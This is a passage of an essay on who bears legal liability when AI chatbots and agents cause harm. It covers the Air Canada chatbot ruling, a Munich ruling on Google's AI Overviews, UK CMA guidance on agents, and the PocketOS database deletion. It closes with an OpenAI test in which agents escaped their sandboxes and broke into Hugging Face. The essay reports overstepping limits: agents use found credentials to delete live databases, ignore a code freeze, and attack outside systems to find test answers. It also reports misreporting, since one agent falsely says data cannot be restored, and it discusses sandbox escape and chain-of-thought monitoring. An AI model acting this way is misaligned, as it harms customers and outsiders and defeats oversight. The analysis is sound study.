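Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and what two $380 fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Based on the fares and taxes listed in the decision, that difference is $670.88, but the decision contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour.

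Rivers did not say which precautions would have been enough. Air Canada gave no evidence about how its chatbot worked or had been tested. Comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's own policy pages would have exposed the mistake, and the Hand formula would favour such an inexpensive check. Air Canada also offered no evidence of the price of a bereavement fare, though it was best placed to prove it, so Rivers assumed that any evidence it had would not have helped its case. Yao would let courts draw a similar inference from a company's missing logs.

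### From wrong answers to wrong actions

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind courts there or anywhere else. A better-prepared airline might have contested points that Air Canada barely argued.

The Air Canada case also concerned a chatbot that only gave information. Negligent misrepresentation requires a person to rely on a false statement, as Moffatt did when buying the tickets. In the rebooking case, the agent exchanged the Lisbon customer's ticket without first telling her anything false, and she made no decision based on what it said. She would probably have to claim, in contract or ordinary negligence, that the travel company had performed its service badly.

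The tribunal's answer to the "separate entity" argument is easier to extend to agents. If a chatbot is part of an airline's website, an agent that issues tickets is part of the airline's booking system, and its power to act does not make it a separate entity. The argument that customers should check for themselves is weaker for such an agent, because it may issue a ticket before the customer can check anything, whereas Moffatt could have followed the link before paying.

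### Google's search summaries

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court rejected that argument in a case brought by people who had not asked the AI anything. It held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that a summary falsely said that a publishing house ran subscription scams under changing names. Jacqueline So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that the system had confused two Munich publishers with other companies.

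The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but Google did not correct the summaries, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). In court, Google argued that users generally understand that AI answers may be inaccurate. It also argued that users were responsible for checking the results, but the court rejected that defence, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

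The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, which leaves little room for that defence. A search provider that lists other people's pages can tell readers to judge those pages for themselves. But when its summary combines facts about different companies into a new accusation, the provider has made its own statement, and the linked pages may not contain the accusation.

The defence is also weak in a case like this because the chance to check protects the publishers only if readers take it, and someone who sees "scam" beside a company's name may simply buy from another company. The publishers could not make anyone check. Unlike Moffatt, who was a user, they were outsiders, like the guesthouse owner in the rebooking case.

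According to the trade magazine Security Management (2026), the court also held that the summaries lack the free-speech protection that a person's opinions may have, because an algorithm produces them. Ayres and Balkin reach a similar conclusion about programs under American law.

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, describes the ruling as the first in Germany to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory content in AI Overviews. It is an interim injunction that bars Google from repeating the claims but does not settle the whole dispute. Google said in June that it would appeal. Like the Canadian decision, the ruling concerns statements software generates for people rather than actions it takes on their behalf.

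### The CMA's rules for businesses that use agents

British guidance deals with agents directly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer protection law in the United Kingdom, and on 9 March 2026 it issued guidance for businesses whose agents deal with customers. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) makes a business responsible for what an agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. (On its research page about agents, the CMA now also links to DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October by four regulators on personal agents.)

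The CMA's rule on suppliers is stricter than the moral argument for a deployer's duty. Under the moral argument, a florist who has bought a finished agent has a weaker duty because she has less control over it. Under the CMA's rule, she is fully responsible to her customers for what the agent does. This is simpler for customers, who can complain to the shop without having to find out who wrote the software. The florist can try to recover her loss from the supplier, but only if their contract allows it, so she should discuss consumer law with the supplier before she buys. The law firm Bristows advises businesses to keep talking to suppliers after the purchase about the updates an agent needs in order to comply.

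The guidance then sets out what a business should do, from telling customers about the agent to correcting its mistakes.

A business has a duty to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, and it should not exaggerate what the AI can do. For example, a customer disputing a large bill may want to deal with a person, while one asking about opening hours may not care. Disclosure would not have helped Moffatt. Neither side suggested that Moffatt had mistaken the chatbot for an employee, and a customer who knows that an answer comes from software may still have no way of telling that it is wrong.

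The CMA uses "training" an agent to mean more than a developer's work on the model. The term also covers giving the agent the right data and prompting it to respect customers' statutory and contractual rights, avoid misleading them, and obtain any consent that consumer law requires. An agent can mislead by omission as well as by false statements, for example by describing a ticket's low price but leaving out an unavoidable baggage charge.

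The business should also test the agent and fix any problems it finds before deployment. The CMA mentions unit testing, which checks one small function at a time against a known correct result. Air Canada, for example, could have asked its chatbot whether a passenger can claim a bereavement fare after travelling, and failed any answer other than no. The CMA also mentions A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system. Companies usually run A/B tests on live customers, so they are a poor substitute for tests before launch. A business that buys its agent must check that the supplier has taken appropriate steps, and may break the law if it does not.

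Once the agent is running, the business should check regularly that it gives the right results and complies with the law. The CMA wants a "human in the loop", which in its examples means someone with appropriate experience who regularly reviews what the agent has done. The phrase often refers to a stricter check, in which a person approves each action in advance. Regular review will reveal a pattern of mistakes but will not prevent the first one.

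A business that finds a problem with its agent should act quickly, for example by changing the agent's prompts or workflow. Speed matters most when the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers, and delay may lead to a breach of the law. Under this standard, Google's failure to correct its summaries after the publishers' letter would look worse than the original mistake.

### The refund example

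One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refund requests. Processing them is harder than it sounds because a customer's right to a refund can come from several sources, each with its own time limit. The limits in this table are the usual ones for goods bought online, except for the 60-day policy, which is invented.

| Reason for the refund | Source of the right | Usual time limit | Possible mistake by the agent |
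|---|---|---|---|
| The goods are faulty | Consumer Rights Act 2015 | 30 days to reject them for a full refund, with other remedies after that | Refusing because the customer has opened the box |
| The customer has changed their mind | Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 | 14 days after delivery to cancel | Demanding a good reason |
| The shop promises a longer returns period | The shop's own terms | 60 days | Applying the 14-day limit |

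The CMA suggests that a reviewer check whether the agent's decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due. It gives the example of an agent that sometimes fails to consider the shop's extended returns policy.

An example with invented figures shows why the reviewer's experience matters. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a week. Of these, 200 arrive after the 14-day limit but within the shop's 60 days, and the agent wrongly refuses 50 of them. A reviewer who reads 100 requests chosen at random has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. A reviewer who knows the returns policy can pick out the late requests and has about a 95% chance after reading just ten of them. The agent's overall accuracy would be 99.5%, even though it failed a quarter of the customers who relied on the extended policy.

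If the shop takes four weeks to find the fault, the agent will have wrongly refused 200 customers, and a new prompt will not help them. The CMA's example ends with the business refining the agent's prompts and workflows. It does not mention refunds for customers already turned away, although the CMA warns elsewhere in the guidance that a business may have to pay compensation. A shop that took its duty to customers seriously would search its records for similar refusals and pay those customers without waiting for complaints. It could do this only if it had kept suitable records, and the guidance does not mention logs.

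The guidance also does not mention least privilege or an emergency stop. These controls matter more for an agent that pays out money than for one that answers questions. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper published with the guidance, described most business agents as bounded, with frequent handovers to staff. But a refund agent with access to a shop's bank account needs a payment limit, which is not in the guidance, as well as a reviewer.

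### Is an agent like an employee?

The CMA compares AI agents with employees without claiming that they have the same legal status. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that vicarious liability does not extend to AI agents in English law, and Bristows notes that it is unsettled whether they are "agents" in the legal sense. Consumer law can avoid this problem because it places duties on the business itself. If a shop misleads a customer about her right to a refund, the shop is in breach whether the false statement came from a clerk, a printed sign or an AI agent.

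Comparing a chatbot to an employee works well when a customer has a complaint. Moffatt dealt with both on the same day. If the employee had given the wrong rule about late requests, the loss would have been the same, and it would be strange if the airline owed a refund for one mistake but not the other. The comparison also reflects the business's control over an agent, which it can choose, instruct, check and take off the job much as it can a clerk.

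The comparison is a worse guide to how much supervision an agent needs, partly because of scale. Suppose fifty clerks handle a shop's refunds and one of them misunderstands the extended returns policy. About one customer in fifty is at risk, and a colleague may notice the mistake. If a single agent handles all the refunds, the same misunderstanding puts every customer who relies on the policy at risk, and there is no colleague applying the rule differently who might notice. The agent may not make the mistake every time, because a language model's answers vary with the customer's wording, but its mistakes have a common cause and are likely to recur in similar cases.

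Having a second copy of the agent check the first does little to solve this, because both may get the policy wrong in the same way. Two clerks who trained together may also share a misunderstanding, but they are less alike than two copies of one model.

The common cause also makes the problem easier to fix. Retraining fifty clerks might take weeks, but changing one instruction can correct every later conversation within hours, so it is fair to expect a business to correct an agent faster than it could correct its staff. The business should test the change first, because a badly worded correction will affect every later conversation just as quickly.

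An agent can also change without the shop doing anything. If the supplier replaces the underlying model overnight, the effect is like replacing the shop's entire staff at once. Tests on the old model are then weak evidence about the new one, so the shop should repeat them.

Unlike an AI agent, a clerk who cheats customers also faces personal penalties. She can lose her job and, in serious cases, may be sued or prosecuted. She might also refuse an instruction to reject every late refund, or report it to the CMA. These possibilities restrain the clerk and, indirectly, her employer. Developers can, however, train a model to refuse some improper instructions.

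The business therefore has to replace those restraints with guardrails. A company that watches its agent only as closely as it would a trusted clerk is probably not watching closely enough. The CMA's advice on testing and monitoring already goes beyond what many shops do for their staff, so the comparison with staff is best understood as a rule about who is responsible to the customer, not about how much care the business should take.

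### What the guidance binds, and what has followed

The law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that the guidance is not legally binding. The legislation behind it is binding, including the Consumer Rights Act 2015 and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. If a shop never appoints a reviewer but its agent always pays the right refunds, it has ignored the CMA's advice without necessarily breaking the law. A shop can also test and monitor its agent diligently and still break the law by misleading a customer. The advice is useful mainly as a sign of what the CMA will look for if something goes wrong.

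It also covers only consumers, so the guesthouse owner, who runs a business and bought nothing from the travel company, would gain little from it. Some questions remain open even for consumers. *AI shopping agents*, an article by the law firm CMS, calls the application of UK consumer law to agents that shop on a customer's behalf "uncertain and untested".

A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the customers affected. For a retailer with a turnover of £500 million, the maximum fine is £50 million.

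Large fines are a response to the fact that people often don't pursue small losses themselves. Moffatt spent more than a year pursuing about $650 from Air Canada, and many people would have given up. Suppose a chatbot's mistake costs 1,000 passengers $650 each, and only ten of them bring claims. The airline pays $6,500 in damages for $650,000 of harm, and those damages may be less than the cost of testing the chatbot properly. A regulator can act on all 1,000 losses at once.

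The CMA has used its new powers mainly on older problems such as hidden charges. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reported in October that the CMA had opened 20 investigations in total and, since April, had imposed over £11.8 million in fines and ordered over £2.3 million in redress. Customers were due roughly £1 for every £5 in fines, which may deter other companies but do not compensate a customer whom an agent wrongly refused.

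Cochrane describes only one AI-related investigation. In July, the CMA began examining how Microsoft presented changes to its Microsoft 365 subscriptions, including the addition of the AI assistant Copilot. The investigation concerns what Microsoft told customers about a product, not whether an AI agent treated them unlawfully.

The CMA has also tried to settle problems before they reach customers. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, the CMA (2026) said Meta had made its terms fairer after several weeks of talks. The CMA announced no enforcement action, but said it would review how Muse worked in practice and act if it had concerns.

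## The PocketOS database deletion: dividing duties along the supply chain

The CMA holds a business responsible to its customers for an agent, whoever supplied it. Customers therefore know where to complain, but the rule doesn't settle which company in the supply chain should have prevented the harm or how those companies should share the cost. Both questions arose at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups in about nine seconds.

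### The deletion and the recovery

Four companies were involved in the incident. Anthropic developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anysphere used in its coding tool, Cursor. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the data. PocketOS was the deployer, and its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. This required an API token, a kind of password that lets one program send commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave full control over everything PocketOS kept on Railway. The agent used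 it to send a single deletion command, and Railway's system deleted the volume at once, without asking anyone to confirm. The volume held the live data, and its backups seemed to be deleted too.

On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. The most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The newest firms were missing from the restored database, although the payment system kept billing them.

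Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once its chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane. By then about two days had passed. One of Railway's engineers explains in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

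Much of the harm to the rental firms therefore came from the delay. A half-hour recovery does little good on Saturday morning if nobody dealing with the customer on Friday knows it is possible. Crane called for cloud providers to publish how quickly they will recover lost data. Such a commitment and an emergency contact who could act on it would have been among the cheapest guardrails available.

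### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. News reports widely quoted this answer as a confession, though The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot.

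The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. When a language model is asked to explain an earlier action, it generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which may have little to do with the process that produced the action. An accusing question also makes an apology more likely. Some of the confession is easy to check against a log, such as whether anyone had requested a deletion or whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, but the claim that it "guessed" is hard to check.

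Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI". Ram Varadarajan, a security executive quoted in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, replied that the agent had not gone rogue but had guessed wrong with root access (unlimited control). His claim that the agent guessed comes from its confession, but his point about access holds regardless of its reasons, because an investigator can establish what the token allowed without knowing them.

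### Why a written rule failed

The agent had instructions that should have stopped it. It later quoted one that barred it from running destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. The deletion did not go through git, a program that tracks changes to code, but a careful engineer would see that a ban on destroying code history applies even more strongly to destroying a customer database. A model might not extend the rule this way, and nobody can write a rule for every case in advance.

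Even a perfectly worded rule in a system prompt only makes some actions less likely. Crane drew the same conclusion: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." If a large company's agents meet 10,000 situations a year in which a deletion looks like a useful shortcut, and the model follows the rule against it in 99.9% of them, the agents will still make about ten forbidden deletions a year.

If Crane's token had covered only web domains, Railway's server would have rejected the deletion command regardless of how the agent interpreted its task. Limiting a token this way follows the principle of least privilege, which Singapore's framework also recommends.

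Least privilege is harder to apply than it sounds, however. PocketOS had put the agent to work in staging, but the agent could use any credential it found, so it could do whatever the most powerful token in any file it could read allowed. Companies therefore also have to search an agent's environment for old passwords and tokens, rather than list only the permissions they meant to give it.

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. It deleted his live database anyway, including records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

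Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, worked on making backups easier to restore, and announced a mode that lets the agent plan without changing code. Replit could make all these changes itself because it supplied the agent, the hosting and the database. Separating the databases would not have helped PocketOS, which already had a separate staging environment, because the token gave the agent a way around that separation.

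Such incidents have continued. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. Another agent reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show after someone gave it access to the production server (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*).

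### What each company could have done

**Anthropic** was the only company that could have trained the model to stop and ask. It says it already trains for this in ambiguous situations, but that training did not prevent the deletion. More training would make such failures rarer for every customer at once, but would not eliminate them. It would also require further research and interrupt more users whose agents were right to carry on. Anthropic had no way of knowing that a token in one company's files controlled live car rental bookings, so it would be unreasonable to expect the model alone to protect them. Its duty is better understood as making dangerous mistakes less frequent and telling customers how often they still occur.

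**Cursor** passed the model's commands to the computer, so it could have held this one until a person approved it. Crane points out that Cursor's documentation advertised "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop actions of this kind. But a reliable filter is difficult to build. The agent used curl, an ordinary program for sending web requests, so a filter would have had to recognise that one word in the request, "volumeDelete", meant the loss of a database, and other cloud providers use different words for such commands.

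A simpler measure would be to stop the agent from reading credentials or contacting outside services that the user has not approved for the task. Users would have to approve more actions, and some would turn the feature off. PocketOS could have achieved much the same by running the agent on an isolated machine with no tokens on it, but Cursor could build the feature once for all its users. Cursor also had some warning. According to Crane, a member of its team had acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent kept running commands despite an explicit order to stop.

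**Railway** had the most effective guardrail, and no other company could have supplied it. Users who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on the API to carry out commands immediately. A delay would mean storing unwanted data for two more days and might inconvenience some of these customers. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API within days of the incident, which suggests that these drawbacks were modest.

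American courts generally exclude later repairs like this one as evidence of negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them, although a claimant may use one to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. Cooper's statement to ABC News may be more useful to a claimant. He said that all the improvements Railway had so far discussed with Crane were in development before the incident, which suggests that the company already saw the need for them. According to Crane, Railway had also promoted a service for connecting AI agents to its platform the day before the deletion. A company that promotes such a service can foresee that some agents will send commands nobody intended.

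Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's powers. Crane says every Railway token was in effect all-powerful, while Abdelwahab says customers could choose narrower ones but the website did not make the choice clear. These narrower tokens limit a program to a particular workspace, project or environment, so one restricted to staging could not have deleted the live database. But the token was for managing domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, even a narrower token might have been able to delete its data. Crane's request for tokens limited by type of action is therefore reasonable even if Railway's account is correct.

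**PocketOS** controlled where it kept the token and whether it had another recent backup. Crane did not know the token's full power, which is a partial excuse because Railway accepts that its website did not make this clear. The excuse is weaker for the backups, because Railway's documentation page *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes all of them. Crane himself quoted the warning, which was still there in December 2026. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many people on X blamed PocketOS as well as its suppliers.

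A backup can be worth its cost even when data loss is unlikely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose PocketOS serves fifty rental firms, and permanently losing three months of bookings would cost each firm $4,000, or $200,000 in total. Suppose also that a nightly copy with another provider costs $600 a year. By the Hand formula, the copy is worth having if it prevents that loss and the yearly chance of the loss is more than 0.3%. For the copy to survive, PocketOS would have to keep the password for it somewhere the agent could not find it.

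Any one of several measures could have prevented most of the damage, which makes it easy for each company to blame the others. Calabresi's test is more useful when applied to each guardrail separately. Railway was the cheapest cost avoider for the instant deletion, because one change to its API protected all its customers, and PocketOS was the cheapest cost avoider for the missing backup, because it knew how much its customers depended on the data. Neither failure excuses the other, since a 48-hour delay before deletion doesn't help if the provider goes bankrupt, and a nightly backup doesn't prevent an outage while the data is being restored.

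### How the contracts divide the loss

The companies' standard terms (Cursor's *Terms of Service*, Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*) put most of the loss on the customer. They disclaim responsibility for certain losses and cap what the company will pay. They also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's costs if a third party makes a claim against it.

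| | Cursor | Railway | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards the customer must provide | Testing, monitoring and other safeguards, if it lets the agent run code automatically | Its own backups | Human review where appropriate |
| Responsibility for lost data | The customer's, if it lets the agent run code automatically | Excluded | Excluded |
| Usual cap on liability | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees |
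| Indemnity from the customer | For claims arising from misuse, among others | For claims arising from the customer's negligence, among others | For claims about the customer's data or prohibited uses |
| Indemnity to the customer | None | For intellectual property claims | For intellectual property claims |

These may not be the exact terms that applied in April. Cursor's terms are undated, and PocketOS may have used Railway under its general terms instead of the enterprise agreement. If PocketOS bought access to the model through Cursor, it may have had no contract with Anthropic. In that case, Anthropic's terms left Cursor to decide where a person should review the model's output, and Cursor's terms passed the responsibility to any customer who switched on automatic execution. Crane does not mention whether he had switched it on.

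Suppose also that PocketOS pays Cursor $200 a month and Railway $500. If the data had been lost for good and PocketOS had compensated all fifty rental firms, it could have recovered at most $1,200 from Cursor and $6,000 from Railway. Together, that is less than 4% of the $200,000 loss, and Railway could refuse even the $6,000 because its agreement excludes lost data. Railway's limits do not apply to gross negligence, but to prove that, PocketOS would have to show a failure much more serious than ordinary carelessness.

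Similar terms are common. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of its output and typically caps damages at a year's fees. It argues that this made commercial sense when a person reviewed each output before acting on it. The law firm Lathrop GPM reviewed the contracts of several agent platforms and found that few addressed the risks specific to agents. In the firm's example, a software company's fraud-detection agent wrongly shuts down a customer's account. The company may have broken its contract with the customer, but whether it can recover the cost from the agent's supplier depends largely on its contract with that supplier.

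There is a case for capping a provider's liability, since a provider that charges $500 a month cannot insure its customers' entire businesses at that price, and the customer usually knows better what its data is worth. But a cap also gives the provider less reason to install guardrails that only it can supply. With a cap, Railway is in much the same position as the travel company that could not lose more than its £2 million in assets, because most of the harm falls on someone else.

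Concern for reputation can partly make up for this. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib. Railway changed its API that week, although its terms probably protected it from any large claim. A customer with a smaller audience might have waited longer for both the data and the API change.

### Insurance

Insurance could pay for losses that the contracts leave with a small company, but insurers are starting to exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that covers any trained system able to create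 content or responses, including code, so a coding agent clearly fits.

These exclusions would probably have made little difference to PocketOS. The standard American general liability policy already states that electronic data is not tangible property, so it would be unlikely to pay for a deleted database. The more relevant policies are cyber insurance, which may cover the cost of restoring data, and technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that a company's product or service failed. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide to the changes, describes cyber policies as the most stable source of cover for AI risks, but says some insurers are narrowing errors and omissions policies. Each policy may then exclude a different part of the same incident, leaving some losses uninsured.

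The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for several types of policy, including errors and omissions. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the exclusion applies to almost any use of AI by the policyholder. If PocketOS had a policy with that exclusion, it might have to pay its customers' claims from its own funds. In July 2026 it was still unclear how many insurers would adopt such exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal, expects some to cover AI for an additional premium instead. That would be better for safety if insurers charged more to companies with weak guardrails, such as those that leave powerful tokens in their files.

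### Could the rental firms recover anything?

The rental firms had signed none of the suppliers' terms. They were outsiders to the agent, but unlike the guesthouse owner in the rebooking case, they were customers of the company that deployed it. Their best claim was against PocketOS, for failing to provide the service they had paid for. How much they could recover would depend on PocketOS's terms, which may cap liability as its suppliers' terms do. Consumer law would be little help because the firms are businesses.

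The rental firms could sue Cursor, Railway or Anthropic without being bound by the liability caps in contracts they never signed. But they would need a legal basis other than contract, probably negligence, and many American courts, like English ones, restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. Even if a claim against Railway succeeded, PocketOS might have to pay for it. The enterprise agreement requires a customer whose negligence led to a claim to cover Railway's costs, and Railway could cite the token in PocketOS's files as evidence of negligence.

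The rental firms got their data back, along with a weekend of help from Crane. That repaired some of the harm, but it did not pay for their staff's time or any rentals they lost. Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but neither his post nor Railway's mentions compensation for the firms. PocketOS should have offered them at least a refund for the outage, because they had paid it to keep their records available and had no say in its choice of agent, token or cloud provider. Railway should have contributed too, since its instant deletion and slow response made the outage much worse, although its standard terms gave it little legal reason to do so.

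## The Hugging Face intrusion: duties to outsiders

At PocketOS, four companies shared control over the agent and its surroundings, and each could blame another. Responsibility was more concentrated in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI had trained the models, chosen their task and built the environment they ran in. Hugging Face had no part in the test and did not know about it.

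### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used fewer safeguards than in its public products to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) whose only outside connection was meant to be an internal service for installing software packages.

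Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form, played a smaller part.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers elsewhere. They left each other notes in the package service, exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed in the notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

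The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI blocks the routes it has found and resumes testing |
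| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part in public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

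Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts detected it, and staff then shut the intruder out and reported the attack to law enforcement. They could tell that the intruder was a swarm of AI agents, but not whose agents they were.

OpenAI also did not know at first that it was responsible for the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again to have them revoked. OpenAI found out that it was responsible because Hugging Face had already revoked some of those credentials in response to the attack, as Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

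### Who was harmed

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal systems, including cloud accounts and staff messaging. They also copied some private test data into public datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and advise its users to replace their access tokens. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

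The attack also affected other outsiders. The agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched part of the attack from there. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had used credentials already exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

The incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data or the products they used. Apart from the damage to OpenAI's systems, all the harm fell on people outside the company, as it did on the guesthouse owner in the rebooking case.

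OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so depending on the terms, Hugging Face might have a kind of contract claim that the guesthouse owner lacks. But selling OpenAI a service does not mean agreeing to let its agents attack, so Hugging Face was still an outsider for this purpose.

### Does an internal test count as deployment?

OpenAI could argue that it had not deployed anything. The research model had no customers, and the company was still finding out what the model could do.

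At least one proposed law makes a similar distinction. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress on 23 July, would require developers to report certain grave incidents, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger, but the exception might have covered it, unless the incident stopped counting as part of the test once the agents got outside it. The draft dates from 13 July, before either company had disclosed the intrusion.

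OpenAI was a deployer in the ordinary sense, because it put agents to work and decided what they could reach. More importantly, the label should make little difference to an outsider. OpenAI had more control over this test than most companies have over an agent they buy. It could also better foresee the danger, because it had told the agents to attack software and removed some of the safeguards that would normally restrain them. A carmaker whose prototype leaves the test track and hits a house is still responsible to the homeowner, even though the car was not yet on sale.

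Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and could not opt out, because it did not know about it. It may have benefited from the testing, since everyone is safer if developers learn what their models can do before releasing them, but a test that stayed inside the sandbox would have given it the same benefit. The break-in itself benefited nobody. In many cases the agents already had the answer they needed, and continued because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it.

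Testing affects how much care is reasonable. A company may have good reason to remove a model's safeguards to measure its abilities, but it then needs stronger safeguards around the model. Stopping a test is also less disruptive than stopping a live service, because no customer is waiting for the result.

A company that exposes strangers to this sort of risk should therefore keep its agents contained and watch for any that get out. If some do, it should promptly tell the people affected, warn the public, and repair the damage. OpenAI did better at responding to the escape than at containing and monitoring its agents.

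### Containment

OpenAI says the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. This only partly excuses the company, because the agents' task was to find flaws, and their sandbox should not have depended on having no undiscovered ones.

The risk grows with the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping on each attempt and that OpenAI runs all 898 tasks ten times. The chance of at least one escape is then about 59%. One escape may be enough, because the first agent out can leave directions for the others, as happened here.

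OpenAI also had warnings from its own systems. On 26 May, agents in one training run reached the internet without permission, while others used strangers' exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no link between that repository and the July attack, but both were the same kind of trespass against the same company. In early July, agents took control of the package service, and their activity caused an outage. OpenAI then closed the escape routes it knew about and resumed testing, but the agents got out again a day later.

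A more careful company would have cut the connection, or given the agents a fixed set of packages, until it understood what had happened. Some tasks would have stopped working and the research would have slowed. By the Hand formula, that burden looks small beside the risk of exposing other people's systems to agents with hacking skills and few safeguards.

Another inexpensive option was to use the standard instructions and controls from OpenAI's products. In later experiments, these cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. In the invented example, a hundredfold reduction would lower the chance of an escape from 59% to about 0.9%. Some of these controls might spoil a test of hacking ability, but an agent told to stay within the test could still attack its assigned target.

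OpenAI has since removed the package service from the research environment involved and is building more isolated sandboxes. It is also training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task appears impossible.

### Monitoring

OpenAI already had a suitable monitor but did not use it on these tests. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works, and flags signs of misconduct. The signs here were obvious. One agent's reasoning included the words "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope."

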